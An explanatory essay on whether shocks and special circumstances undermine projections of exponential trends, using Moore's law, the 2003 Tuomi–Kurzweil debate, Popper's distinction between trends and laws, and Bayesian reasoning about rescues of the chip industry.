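# Do shocks and special circumstances undermine the projection of a long exponential trend?

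## What does it mean to project a long exponential trend, and what can upset it?

Many quantities in technology, economics and biology have grown for long periods by a roughly constant percentage a year. Forecasters often extrapolate such a trend, which means they assume it will continue at its past rate. Critics reply that the growth rested on unusual conditions that may not last, or that a war, a financial crash or some other event could disrupt it. Whether these objections weaken the forecast depends on what it assumed and on how such events affect a quantity that grows this way.

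### Exponential growth and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when every equal stretch of time multiplies it by the same factor. The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, contrasts this with growth by addition, where each year contributes the same fixed amount. With a starting value x0 and a doubling time d, the value after a time t is

x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/d)

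After one doubling time the exponent equals 1 and the quantity is twice its starting value; after three doubling times it is eight times as large. The best-known projection of this sort is Gordon Moore's. In 1965 Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on the most cost-efficient chips had been doubling every year. Ilkka Tuomi explains in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, a critical history from 2002, that Moore started from a 1959 chip with a single transistor and expected 65,000 components by 1975. The formula gives almost the same figure, since sixteen yearly doublings of 1 make 65,536.

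Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the formula into

log2 x(t) = log2 x0 + t/d

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d. So on a chart with a logarithmic vertical scale, where each step up multiplies instead of adding, an exponential trend is a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. If the line starts to flatten, the doubling time is getting longer. Kurzweil thinks the history of technology bends the other way, with the growth rate itself growing exponentially.

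Logarithmic charts make bumps look small. By Tuomi's figures, Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. That is about fourteen doublings in 29 years, or one every two years on average. On a chart spanning those fourteen doublings, an event that permanently halved the transistor count would lower the line by a fourteenth of the vertical axis, and a casual reader would probably miss it. Errors in the slope, however, compound. Tuomi calculates that over four decades, the results of a one-year and a three-year doubling time differ by a factor of about 100 million.

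For a falling price the matching figure is the halving time. If a price falls by a fraction r each year, it is (1 − r)^t of its original level after t years, and it reaches one half after

h = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − r)) years

A price that falls 32% a year (r = 0.32) has a halving time of h = 0.693 / 0.386 = 1.80 years, or just under 22 months. The shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage works well for small rates but gives 26 months here.

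Tuomi makes an easy mistake in this conversion. He translates yearly price falls of 20% and 30% into halving times of 45 and 32 months, but those are the doubling times for prices *rising* at those rates. The correct halving times are about 37 and 23 months. The error matters because he was testing the popular claim that the cost of computing halves every 18 months. He reports that quality-adjusted desktop prices fell 41% a year in the late 1990s, which he converts to a halving time of 24 months. The correct figure is just under 16 months, which is shorter than the 18 months in the claim he rejected.

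### What an extrapolation assumes

The formula for exponential growth has no term for customers, investors, wars or the laws of physics. Tuomi illustrates this with a bank account. Money grows exponentially at a fixed interest rate if the interest is reinvested, and once the rate is set, future growth depends only on the current balance. In practice, the bank must also stay solvent and the owner must make no withdrawals. Anyone who extrapolates a trend similarly assumes that the causes of past growth will keep working with the same combined strength, or that new causes will replace them in time.

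Forecasters seldom write this premise down, but Moore wrote down part of it. He argued that existing optical techniques could pack components densely enough, and that nothing fundamental prevented better yields (the share of manufactured chips that work). "Only the engineering effort is needed," he wrote. According to Tuomi, Moore also implicitly assumed that design costs and the cost of building and financing factories would stay negligible, and that there would be demand for all those components.

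Long projections depend on new techniques replacing old ones, since few single techniques improve for very long. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil describes each technique as following an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off as the technique nears its limits. As those limits come into view, he says, the pressure to find a new technique rises, and the new technique then starts its own S-curve. He counts five such techniques in a century of computing, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and the exponential trend holds across the whole series rather than for any one technique.

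When one technology replaces another, one measure of progress can keep growing exponentially while another stops. Processor clock speed, the rate at which a chip steps through its operations, stopped improving exponentially in 2004. The number of transistors per chip kept growing exponentially because manufacturers switched to putting several processor cores on one chip, as Rieber points out in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. An exponential forecast of clock speed made in 2003 would have failed, while one of transistor counts would have succeeded, though both would have been based on much the same history. Kurzweil usually prefers a third measure, price-performance, which is the amount of computing that a fixed sum buys.

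Forecasters can project a trend without assuming that shocks will stop. According to the textbook chapter *What can be forecast?*, they normally assume that the *way* in which the environment is changing will continue, so an economy with a history of booms and busts will go on having them. If a trend line covers a century with several depressions, its average slope already includes their effects, and extending it can allow for more of the same. The assumption would fail if future shocks were larger, more frequent, or different in kind from those in the record.

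How far to trust the premise that a trend will continue depends on how well people understand its causes. The reference entry *What Can Be Forecast?* compares tomorrow's sunrise, which astronomers can time very precisely, with currency exchange rates, which hardly anyone can predict. Most long exponential trends presumably lie somewhere in between. Their records are regular enough to suggest a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but they have many causes, some of them unknown.

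### Shocks and special circumstances

A shock is an event at a particular time that pushes a quantity off its expected path. Examples in Castle and Hendry's *Modelling our Changing World* (2019) include the two world wars, the influenza epidemic of 1918–20, the crash of 1929, the oil crises of the 1970s and the financial crisis that began in 2008. Shocks can also be welcome, such as the discovery of penicillin, which the book includes among events that change how a series behaves.

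A special circumstance is a condition that a trend depended on for some period and that is not guaranteed to last or recur. Examples include cheap energy, a material that engineers can still shrink, or a group of investors willing to pay for ever larger factories. Such a circumstance need not have a date, and it may fade without any newsworthy event. Castle and Hendry make a related distinction between sudden breaks and the slower effects of changing technology, social mores or legislation, which make the relationships between variables drift.

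Computing has examples of both a shock and a special circumstance. The cost of hard-drive storage had been falling exponentially for about 30 years when a shock, the October 2011 floods in Thailand, destroyed some of the factories, and prices rose for a while. Rieber contrasts this with clock speed, where physical limits stopped the trend. That trend had depended on a special circumstance, which was that clocks still had physical room to get faster.

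Moore revised his own forecast because of a similar exhaustion. In 1975 he attributed a 20-fold gain in component count since 1959 to larger chips and another 32-fold gain to finer dimensions. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning better ways of isolating components and laying them out. He judged that this source, the largest of the three, was nearly used up, so he lengthened his expected doubling time from one year to two, although no crash or war had forced him to. Tuomi doubts Moore's total gain, because he does not accept that the 1975 chip Moore used as his endpoint, which stored 16,384 bits, contained anything like 64,000 components.

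Shocks and special circumstances often act together. A flood in one country could raise the price of disk drives only because enough of the world's production was there. That concentration was one of the conditions under which the trend had held, and few buyers had reason to think about it until the flood. Rieber notes that several computing firms had priced their services expecting storage to keep getting cheaper, and that they struggled, and sometimes failed, to keep to those prices.

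For shocks, it helps a forecaster to know how often they have occurred and what happened to the trend afterwards. For a special circumstance, it helps to know whether it still holds, how long it is likely to last, and whether anything could replace it.

### Three effects of a shock

A shock may cause a temporary departure, in which the quantity falls below its trend line and then grows faster than usual until it returns, so a projection made before the shock eventually proves right. It may cause a level shift, a lasting jump after which growth resumes at the old rate. On a logarithmic chart, the new line then runs parallel to the old one. Or it may change the growth rate, so that the new line has a different slope and moves steadily away from the old one. Each of these changes can be upward or downward.

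A quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in ten years, since 2^(10/2) = 32. If a shock stops growth for two of those years, the quantity grows 2^(8/2) = 16-fold. If the shock instead lengthens the doubling time to four years for all ten years, the quantity grows 2^(10/4), or about 5.7-fold. The table shows the same quantity over a longer period. In the temporary case, growth stops for two years and the quantity returns to its original trend by the end of the next two.

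| Years after the shock | No shock | Temporary departure | Level shift (two years lost) | Change of growth rate (doubling every four years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 32 | 32 | 16 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 512 | 32 |

After the level shift, the quantity stays at half its projected value forever and reaches every milestone two years late, which is a minor problem for most purposes. Under slower growth, the delay keeps increasing. The quantity reaches the 32-fold mark in year 20 instead of year 10, and the 1,024-fold mark in year 40 instead of year 20. Early data can rank the three disruptions in the wrong order, because slower growth causes the smallest shortfall at the two-year point. Its shortfall matches that of the two-year stoppage in year four and keeps growing after that.

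A slowdown like the one in this example happened with DRAM chips, the main working memory of computers. A computer architecture textbook by Hennessy and Patterson, which Rieber quotes, reports that the chips' capacity quadrupled every three years for two decades. From 1998 it doubled only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. Manufacturing difficulties caused the slowdown. Such changes occur often in time series and are hard to predict, according to Castle, Doornik and Hendry in *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*.

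The three effects are easier to tell apart in yearly growth figures than in the level. In a temporary departure, one or more bad years are followed by some unusually good ones. In a level shift, the bad years are followed by ordinary ones. After a change of growth rate, every later year is worse than the old average. This is an example of what Castle and Hendry call a location shift, a change in the mean around which a series varies. They regard location shifts as the main cause of forecast failure, because a forecaster who keeps using the old mean keeps erring in the same direction.

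When a shock hits, though, a forecaster has only the first error to go on. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, study what a forecaster can learn from the next few. Their example is British consumer price inflation, which climbed from mid-2021 to over 9% in 2022 while the Bank of England made large forecast errors. They argue that a run of growing errors with the same sign most likely means a sudden unexpected shift, and that the forecaster can then test whether isolated outliers, a location shift or a broken trend describes it best.

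The 2011 Thai floods show how hard it can be to diagnose a departure from a trend. Rieber found that hard-drive prices stayed comparatively flat after the initial rise. That looks more like a change of growth rate than the temporary departure, or at worst level shift, one would expect when firms can rebuild their factories. The floods may have done lasting harm to the industry. One of the factors sustaining the trend may also have been weakening already, with the floods obscuring the change. The price series alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

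### The two positions

In a 2003 reply to Tuomi, Kurzweil argued that every evolutionary process, biological or technological, depends on special circumstances, so their presence does not show that a trend is ending. He regards exponential growth as a feature of any such process and technology as a primary example. The opposing view is that anyone projecting a trend must say which conditions it needs, how likely those conditions are to last and what shocks could do to the trend. Tuomi's history of the chip industry provides much of the material for this view. He describes an industry that grew under "very special economic conditions" and hit its limits several times, with new markets such as calculators and personal computers repeatedly rescuing it. He writes that exponential growth is very uncommon in the real world and that it "usually ends when it starts to matter."

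## What did Tuomi and Kurzweil argue about special circumstances?

Kurzweil published his theory of technological progress in 2001. Tuomi published a critique of Moore's law in November 2002, then a second paper, *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change*, which criticized Kurzweil by name. They debated at a Stanford University conference in September 2003. According to the organizers' announcement, reprinted as Nanotechnology Now's *Technological Acceleration* (2003), Tuomi argued that users had invented new social uses for chips faster than engineers could improve the chips. An attendee's blog post, *accelerating change 2003* (2003), reported that the 3D video link meant to bring Kurzweil in from Boston failed. Kurzweil published a written reply later that month.

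### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil argues that evolutionary processes, including biological evolution and technology, keep getting faster because they build each stage with the best methods of the stage before. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. In Edge's *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?* (2004) he gives computers as an example. Engineers drew the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, but later designers used computers to work out many details of the next generation.

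Money adds another feedback loop. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and that speeds up further progress. Kurzweil turns both loops into a small model, in which V is computing power per dollar, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N is total spending on computing. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to all the computing people buy, which is N · V. With k as a constant, that means

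dW/dt = k · N · W

If spending stays constant, W grows exponentially at the rate kN, and so does V. If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate kN does too, and Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth. The formula he prints for this case is wrong, because it works out to an exponential of t², whose growth rate rises only linearly. But the curve he fitted to twentieth-century machines is a true double exponential. On it, the doubling time of computing power per $1,000 fell from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000.

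The equations do not explain why spending should grow. Kurzweil says that better value attracts resources, but the equations leave this out. In the model, spending (N) depends only on the date, so it would keep rising even if computers stopped getting cheaper. Much of Tuomi's history is about this gap, because he asks where the industry's customers came from.

Kurzweil had also answered an older objection, that exponential growth runs out of resources, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until food and space run short. He replied that an evolutionary process has two relatively unbounded resources: the order it has already built up and the "chaos" of its environment. For technology, that chaos includes "ever changing market conditions." So Kurzweil already saw market upheavals as a resource for growth before Tuomi's critique appeared.

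### Irregular growth and four rescues

Tuomi argued in part that the trend was never regular. Most charts of Moore's law show a few well-known processors, but Tuomi plotted all of Intel's up to the Pentium III and Celeron. He found that transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the introduction of the 80386 family, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Over ten years, those rates would multiply the count by about 44, 12 and 5.

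Tuomi warns that these numbers come from statistical trends through irregular data. For the middle period he also gives two individual counts, 275,000 transistors in 1988 and 1.4 million at the end of 1992, which imply a doubling roughly every two years. The slower 33-month trend presumably reflects the many variants Intel released in between. Counts jumped in the late 1990s because Intel moved fast memory from separate chips onto the processor. This change took the 300 MHz Celeron from 7.5 million to 19 million transistors within a couple of months in 1998.

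From 1971 to 2000, the irregularities largely cancel out, and the average doubling time is close to Moore's two years. This is in tension with Tuomi's conclusion that Moore's law "never was valid." Doubling every 18 months, the version most people quote, would have given about 1.5 billion transistors in 2000 instead of 42 million.

Tuomi's more important argument concerns demand. He lists four occasions when a new market rescued the chip industry after an earlier source of growth had failed. Digital clocks and calculators came first, followed by minicomputers and mainframes. The IBM PC and Microsoft's software revived the industry in the mid-1980s, when chip makers could hardly earn anything. A decade later, the internet created demand for memory, disks and processors that could handle images, sound and video.

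Tuomi relies on Moore himself for the earliest crisis. In *Are We Really Ready for VLSI²?*, a January 1979 keynote at Caltech, Moore (1979) pointed to a gap between 1965 and 1968 in his own chart of the most complex chips on sale. (VLSI is very-large-scale integration, the next step up in chip complexity.) Manufacturers in those years struggled to find products that needed chips as complex as they could make. They tried to divide computers into complex blocks, but each block needed more wires to the outside than a chip package could hold, and each tended to be unique. Moore remembered discussing how to make several hundred new part types every week, in volumes of 10 to 100 each.

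The calculator avoided both difficulties because it needed about four chips with 40 pins each and sold in large numbers. Memory chips also avoided them, because every computer needs memory and extra circuitry on the chip reduced the number of wires it required. Moore acknowledged that these products had not solved the original problems. "They were simply circumvented," he said, and the industry had found other markets to keep itself busy.

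A later slump was harsher. Tuomi quotes Moore's recollection that customers in 1983 were asking for three times what the industry thought it could make. Manufacturers added capacity as fast as they could, but demand was only about a third of what customers had predicted, and prices collapsed. Intel cut a third of its workforce, closed about a dozen factories, and gave up the DRAM business it had led rather than spend $400 million on new plants. Tuomi also finds that the speed ratings of Intel's processors, measured in instructions per second, stopped rising for about three and a half years from 1982.

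Tuomi argues that progress continued for so long because chip and software companies drove each other's growth. New software needed faster chips, faster chips allowed more demanding software, and buyers outside these industries had little influence. He expected this pattern to end soon because computing was growing beyond a couple of percent of national economies, so its usefulness to buyers would start to matter, and because open-source software was separating the economics of operating systems from those of chips. He doesn't say when the pattern would end or what growth rate would follow, so his prediction is hard to evaluate.

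### Whether the data are exponential

Kurzweil began his reply with the data, maintaining that they still show exponential growth and objecting to how Tuomi converted yearly price falls into halving times. Kurzweil is clearly right about the conversion, since Tuomi used the formula for rising prices, which affects every halving time he gives. The table corrects Tuomi's quality-adjusted figures for personal computers, which come from two sets of estimates he cites, by Berndt and colleagues and by Pakes.

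| Estimate | Yearly price fall | Tuomi's halving time | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berndt, 1976–89 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Berndt, 1989–94 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Berndt, 1994–99 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Pakes, 1995–2000 | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

The Berndt figures now seem to favor Kurzweil, because the halving time keeps shrinking, as double exponential growth requires. But for nearly the same years as the last Berndt row, Pakes's method gives a halving time almost three times as long. Correcting the formula shortens Tuomi's halving times by only between a sixth and a third, so the choice of method matters much more than the correction. The correction also doesn't undermine Tuomi's conclusion that nobody knew how to measure quality-adjusted computer prices.

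The correction does change what Tuomi's chip price figures imply. He reports that quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell 35% a year from 1985 to 1996, halving about every 19 months. Memory prices halved about every 16 months in the late 1970s and every 18 months in the early 1980s, after which halving took about 40 months. So the popular claim that prices halve every 18 months was roughly true of some chips for about a decade at a time. It was not true of complete computers until the 1990s, and then only according to the Berndt estimates.

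Tuomi has the stronger case on what Moore said. Moore's forecasts for components used doubling times of one year and later two, yet Tuomi found that Intel's website in April 2002 credited the 1965 paper with a doubling every 18 months. The industry's 2001 technology roadmap defined Moore's law the same way but based its near-term microprocessor forecasts on a doubling time of three years. In his 2003 talk *No Exponential is Forever*, Moore traces the 18-month figure to an Intel colleague, Dave House, who was estimating processor performance rather than the number of components. Moore had used the figure himself at least once. In a footnote, Tuomi quotes him predicting in 1997 that performance would double every 18 to 24 months.

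Kurzweil avoided this error in his 2001 essay, which gives the two-year rate and dates it to the mid-1970s. But he did go from transistor counts to computing power, a step Tuomi warns about. Kurzweil writes that chips with twice as many transistors also run twice as fast, so computing power quadruples every 24 months. By Tuomi's figures, the clock speed of desktop computers rose only about fourfold in their first decade and less than tenfold between 1986 and 1995. Doubling every two years would have produced a 32-fold increase in ten years.

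Tuomi and Kurzweil disagree partly about which quantity to plot. Kurzweil's curve shows how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money buys, on machines going back to the 1890 US census. Tuomi doubts that computing power can be defined consistently enough for such a curve, because the test programs changed as the uses of computers changed, and because heavier software consumed much of the gain. This is a fair objection to anyone who equates calculations with usefulness. Kurzweil's claim holds up if it is only about the price of calculation. The growth was enormous and lasted a century, and he never said that its rate was constant.

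### Whether cheaper chips create their own markets

Kurzweil argued that the rescues were not luck, because falling chip prices made new products possible and those products brought in new customers. If he is right, the rescues Tuomi listed were effects of the trend, and there is reason to expect more of them as long as prices keep falling.

Tuomi writes that the semiconductor industry "actively and aggressively created markets" instead of filling existing needs. He describes how Robert Noyce, later a co-founder of Intel, sold chips in the early 1960s for less than they cost to make because he expected costs to fall. Moore recalled that customers were reluctant. One aerospace company told him that its systems used 16 versions of one basic circuit, with an expert for each, and that a standard part would never work. Noyce then priced the chip below the cost of the separate components. Moore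 said the industry learned to cut prices and "let the elasticity of the market bail you out."

Elasticity here means how strongly sales respond to price. If halving the price of a transistor exactly doubles sales, revenue stays the same, so revenue grows only if sales more than double. According to Moore's figures, the number of transistors shipped annually grew about 300 million-fold over 35 years and the industry's revenue grew 80-fold, so the average price must have fallen by a factor of nearly 4 million, or about 22 halvings. Revenue therefore rose by roughly 22% for each halving of the price, since 1.22^22 is about 80. Inflation and general economic growth presumably account for part of this. Still, customers kept responding to lower prices by spending more on chips throughout all four of Tuomi's rescues.

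In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil had an answer for the internet, which looks like the hardest rescue to credit to the chip industry. The network grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s, when few people noticed, and from 20 million to 80 million over two years a decade later. He argues that anyone who had plotted the earlier numbers could have predicted the later boom. That makes the boom much less of a lucky accident, though it does not show that cheap chips caused it.

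Cheap chips were probably necessary for each of the new markets, but they did not guarantee that one would arrive on time. Manufacturers waited about three years for one in the 1960s, and falling prices did not stop the slump in 1984. Even the people closest to the industry could not predict the new uses. Apart from memory, Moore said in 1979, "I haven't the slightest idea on how to take advantage of VLSI." Someone who trusted the market argument then would have been right to expect new uses, but could not have said what they would be or when they would come.

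Tuomi also cites a gloomier reading of the same price history. The economist Robert Gordon suggested that computer prices fell so fast because each additional increase in computing power was worth less and less to buyers. If so, manufacturers were working hard to keep buyers interested in a nearly saturated market. Moore's revenue figures are evidence against this up to 2003, but they cannot rule it out for later years.

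Moore's view falls somewhere between Tuomi's and Kurzweil's. He said the fall in cost required "some really special things," including a "fantastically elastic market." Kurzweil treats this responsiveness of demand to price as part of a general law. If Moore is right, the feedback from low prices to new markets is a special circumstance and could weaken.

In Kurzweil's model, if spending stopped growing, N would be constant and computing power per dollar would still grow exponentially, but no longer at an accelerating rate. Only a fall in spending would slow the growth. So even if Tuomi was right about demand, growth could still be exponential, though not doubly exponential, provided that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing. This is a large assumption. Moore found that the work needed to define and design a chip was doubling every two and two-thirds years, and that with rising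 wages and other costs, the cost of this work doubled about every two years, as fast as the chips' complexity. Design costs per component were therefore not falling.

The economist Arnold Kling raises a related doubt about what happens once engineers can no longer shrink transistors. Kurzweil names several technologies that could take over, but Kling says Kurzweil gives no reason why they should improve at the same rate. The market argument doesn't provide a reason either, because even if customers badly want cheaper computing, we can't infer from that how quickly three-dimensional circuits will improve.

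### Physical limits

Kurzweil conceded in his reply that every exponential trend has a limit, but he thought the physical limits of computing were a long way off. In 2001 he had written that Moore's law would end no later than 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, but that the limits set by matter and energy would not matter for another century or more. He and Tuomi hardly differ on when transistors would stop shrinking. Tuomi cites a calculation that by 2020 a transistor would have less than one electron available to switch it.

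Exponential growth can reach a limit that looks distant fairly soon. A limit ten times as high takes only 3.3 more doublings to reach, which is under seven years at a doubling every two years. Tuomi makes this point but exaggerates it, claiming that a tenfold error in estimating the limits would shift the date by "at most a few months." He does not base his forecast on physical limits, because he thought customers and costs would matter sooner. The trend could therefore stop well short of the physical limits even if Kurzweil is right about how far away they are.

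### What "there are always special circumstances" can prove

Kurzweil's other answer was the general one, that every evolutionary process depends on special circumstances. His example was the impact that ended the dinosaurs.

This argument is independent of the market argument. Evolution did not produce the impact that killed the dinosaurs. If the rescues resembled that impact, they came from outside the chip industry and the industry was lucky to get them, which contradicts the market argument. One could also accept that cheap chips create their own markets while doubting that we can learn anything about chips from biological evolution.

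The market argument gives a cause of continued growth, and we can test it by checking whether revenue rises as prices fall, or how long the industry waits for its next large market. The general appeal to special circumstances gives no such cause. If special circumstances accompany every evolutionary process at every stage, they were present in good years and bad ones, so we can't use them to predict which will come next. The appeal is a good reply to the claim that the trend was lucky and must therefore end, but it gives equally little support to the claim that the trend will continue, because Kurzweil could have made the same reply in any year, including the last year of the trend.

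Kurzweil's reply also misses part of Tuomi's argument. Some of Tuomi's language does invite the reply, such as his remark that chips evolved under "very special economic conditions." But Tuomi adds that "these conditions are changing," citing computing's growing share of the economy and the spread of open-source software. To answer that, Kurzweil needed to show that those changes were not happening or would not matter, and only his market argument addresses this. Tuomi, however, does little to show that they would matter. He offers no estimate of how large computing could grow before buyers became choosy, and no evidence that free operating systems were reducing demand for chips.

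## When is a special circumstance evidence that a trend will end?

The philosopher Karl Popper addressed a general version of this dispute in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which argues against the idea that history follows laws that scholars can use to predict its course. In Section 27, he argues that there is no law of evolution. Kurzweil presents his law of accelerating returns as such a law, covering both living things and technology, so Popper's reasons apply to it directly.

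### Popper on laws and trends

For Popper, a universal law is a statement about all processes of a certain kind, which scientists can test on new cases. But life on Earth evolved only once, and human society has had only one history, so a description of either is a statement about a single process, however many laws of chemistry or heredity were at work in it. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, which reprints long passages from Popper's book, includes his example of someone who has only ever seen one caterpillar and could not predict from watching it grow that it would become a butterfly.

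Popper accepted that trends exist and that statisticians can measure them. His usual example was population growth, which may continue for centuries and then change within a few decades. A trend depends on what he called initial conditions, the particular facts that we must add to a law to predict anything from it. He illustrated this with a thread that can carry one pound and breaks under a two-pound weight. The law gives the breaking strength of threads of that kind. The initial conditions are that this thread is of that kind and that the weight on it is two pounds.

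Section 28 applies the same analysis to a trend. Suppose astronomers found that all the planets were drifting towards the sun. Newton's physics could explain the drift if a gas between the planets resisted their motion, and the drift would continue as long as the gas remained. An astronomer who plotted the drift without knowing about the gas might take it for a law of nature. In the terms used here, the gas is a special circumstance.

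Popper thought the central mistake of historicism was to believe in "trends which, like laws, do not depend on initial conditions." He said that to avoid this mistake we must keep trying to imagine conditions under which a trend would disappear. For example, Karl Marx had described a trend towards the accumulation of means of production, which Popper said would hardly persist in a rapidly shrinking population. The population might shrink for reasons outside economics, such as the effects of an industrial environment on people's bodies. Popper accused historicists of "a poverty of imagination" because they never look for such conditions, finding the end of their favorite trend unthinkable.

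This charge fits Kurzweil only in part. He did imagine ways for growth to end, and he predicted when transistors would stop shrinking, but he seems to have given less thought to what would happen if customers lost interest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Hudelson made a similar defense of Marx in 1980, arguing that Marx did not confuse trends with laws in the way Popper suggested. Calling a trend a law doesn't prove that someone thinks it unconditional. Moore himself stated several of the conditions for "Moore's law".

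### What Popper allows a forecaster to do

Trends that lasted for centuries depended on initial conditions just as much as trends that collapsed within a few years, so Popper's account does not contradict Kurzweil's general reply to Tuomi.

In section 28, Popper grants that if we have reason to expect a trend's conditions to persist, we may expect the trend to persist too, and may base predictions on it much as we do on a law. So he does not claim that a trend must be ending because it has conditions. He also supports people who try to state those conditions as exactly as they can. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's stricter summary, trends cannot support predictions of any kind because they may reverse when their conditions change. That summary matches section 27 but omits the concession in section 28.

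The concession does not cover unconditional predictions of society's distant future. Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse unconditionally because they know the laws and know that the conditions hold. Popper thought this possible only for systems that are well isolated, stationary and recurrent, like the solar system. The chip industry is none of these. A flood, a new kind of software or a change in the cost of borrowing can affect it from outside, and it never returns to an earlier state. On Popper's terms, a projection of Moore's law is therefore a conditional forecast that holds only if stated events do not occur.

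*Philosophy and Ideology* (Jordan, 1963) builds on Popper's analysis to argue that forecasts from trends are more reliable over short periods. Demographers assume that whatever governs births and deaths will stay much the same, and their forecasts often do well over a short period. Over a longer period, a condition has more time to change and an unexpected force has more time to interfere. Jordan adds that even a forecaster who knows several of the conditions can never be certain of having considered them all. *Predictions*, a post on the Understanding Society blog, also says that the most defensible predictions project stable trends into the near future.

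Jordan then claims that when a forecast from a trend succeeds, we can conclude only that the trend persisted. On this view, further growth in computing after 2003 would not confirm Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, because anyone could have made the same forecast by extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart. I would soften this slightly, because a success supports any theory that made it more likely than rival theories did. Kurzweil's theory would gain support from an outcome that plain extrapolation did not lead us to expect, such as a doubling time that kept shrinking.

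Rozov (1997), in *In memory of Sir Karl Raimund Popper*, accepts Popper's warning about trends but thinks historians can explain many of them with "middle-range" laws (sociologist Robert Merton's term), which hold only within certain limits. Popper objected that a law confined to one period isn't properly a law, because scientists look for laws of unlimited validity. Rozov answers that natural scientists use limited laws all the time. For example, light spreads differently through crystals, liquids and gases, so a different law applies once ice melts. He agrees that someone must then explain the change from one law to another.

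Chip buyers' responsiveness to price could be a middle-range law of this sort. A forecaster who relies on it needs to know where it stops holding, for instance the share of income beyond which buyers would not increase their spending on chips.

Popper also argued that nobody can predict future discoveries by scientific means, so nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on them, technology in particular. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, wonders what futurists like Kurzweil would make of this. Kurzweil could presumably answer that he forecasts the price of calculation and leaves open which inventions will lower it. A life insurer similarly forecasts the number of deaths without knowing who will die. But the insurer has millions of deaths to count, while Kurzweil has only five computing techniques and can't know in advance that a sixth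 exists.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to say when a circumstance counts against a trend. Let E mean that the trend ends within ten years, and C that it has a certain special circumstance. Then

P(E | C) / P(not E | C) = [P(E) / P(not E)] × [P(C | E) / P(C | not E)]

The left side is the odds that the trend will end, given the circumstance. The first factor on the right is the odds before we knew of the circumstance. The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how often the circumstance occurs among trends that are about to end, divided by how often it occurs among trends that are not. The circumstance is evidence that the trend will end if this ratio is above one, and evidence that it will last if the ratio is below one.

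Suppose we start with a 20% chance that a trend will end within ten years, which is odds of 1 to 4. We then learn that it has depended on special circumstances. If all trends do, the probability of finding this is 1 whether or not the trend is about to end. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore 1, and the chance stays at 20%. Neither a critic nor a defender of the projection can use this fact to change that estimate.

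A special circumstance is evidence that a trend will end when the trend relies on a named condition with a known expiry. Suppose that 60% of trends about to end rely on a condition that will lapse within the decade, and that only 15% of other trends do. Such reliance is then four times as common among trends about to end, so finding it raises the odds of an end from 1 to 4 to even, or from a 20% chance to 50%. These percentages are invented, but anyone who treats an expiring condition as a warning implicitly assumes something like them.

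Kurzweil's account of successive techniques suggests a lower ratio, because it implies that expiring conditions are also common among trends that continue. If the second figure is 40% instead of 15%, the ratio drops to 1.5 and the chance of an end to about 27%. The physical limit on transistor size, which both men placed around 2020, was strong evidence that transistors would stop shrinking. It was weaker evidence that the price of calculation would stop falling, because that price had kept falling after several earlier techniques were exhausted.

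Trends also differ in how many circumstances they depend on and whether anything could replace those circumstances. A trend that needs all of five separate conditions is more fragile than one that needs any one of the five, though both "depend on special circumstances." If each condition has an independent 2% chance of lapsing every year, a trend that needs all five has about a 36% chance of lasting a decade, compared with 82% for a trend that needs a single condition. So the ratio of one applies to the bare statement that a trend has special circumstances, but need not apply once someone specifies them.

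A determined critic can find something unusual in the history of any trend, whether or not the trend is about to end. A list of lucky breaks is therefore weak evidence that the trend will end, but we should give more weight to any item on the list that can be shown to be running out.

### Four rescues and a uniform prior

The four rescues on Tuomi's list might seem to tell us something about the chance of a fifth. Let p be the chance that a rescue arrives when the trend needs one. Suppose we start out with no idea what p is and treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the chance is p each time and the occasions are independent, the probability of four rescues in a row is p⁴. Large values of p make this record much likelier than small ones do, so after seeing it our uncertainty about p follows the density

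f(p) = 5p⁴

where the 5 makes the total probability equal 1. The chance that the next rescue succeeds is the average of p over this density:

∫₀¹ p · 5p⁴ dp = 5/6

The chance that the next four all succeed is the average of p⁴:

∫₀¹ p⁴ · 5p⁴ dp = 5/9

So the fifth rescue has a probability of about 83%, and another run of four has a probability of about 56%. The second figure is 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 × 8/9 = 5/9, because each further success would raise our estimate of p. Using (5/6)⁴ instead would ignore those increases and wrongly give 48%.

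After n successes and no failures, the chance that the next m all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). This is a form of the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace added that someone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident than the rule implies. Understanding the causes of a trend should also change our confidence that it will continue, but it could make us less confident instead of more.

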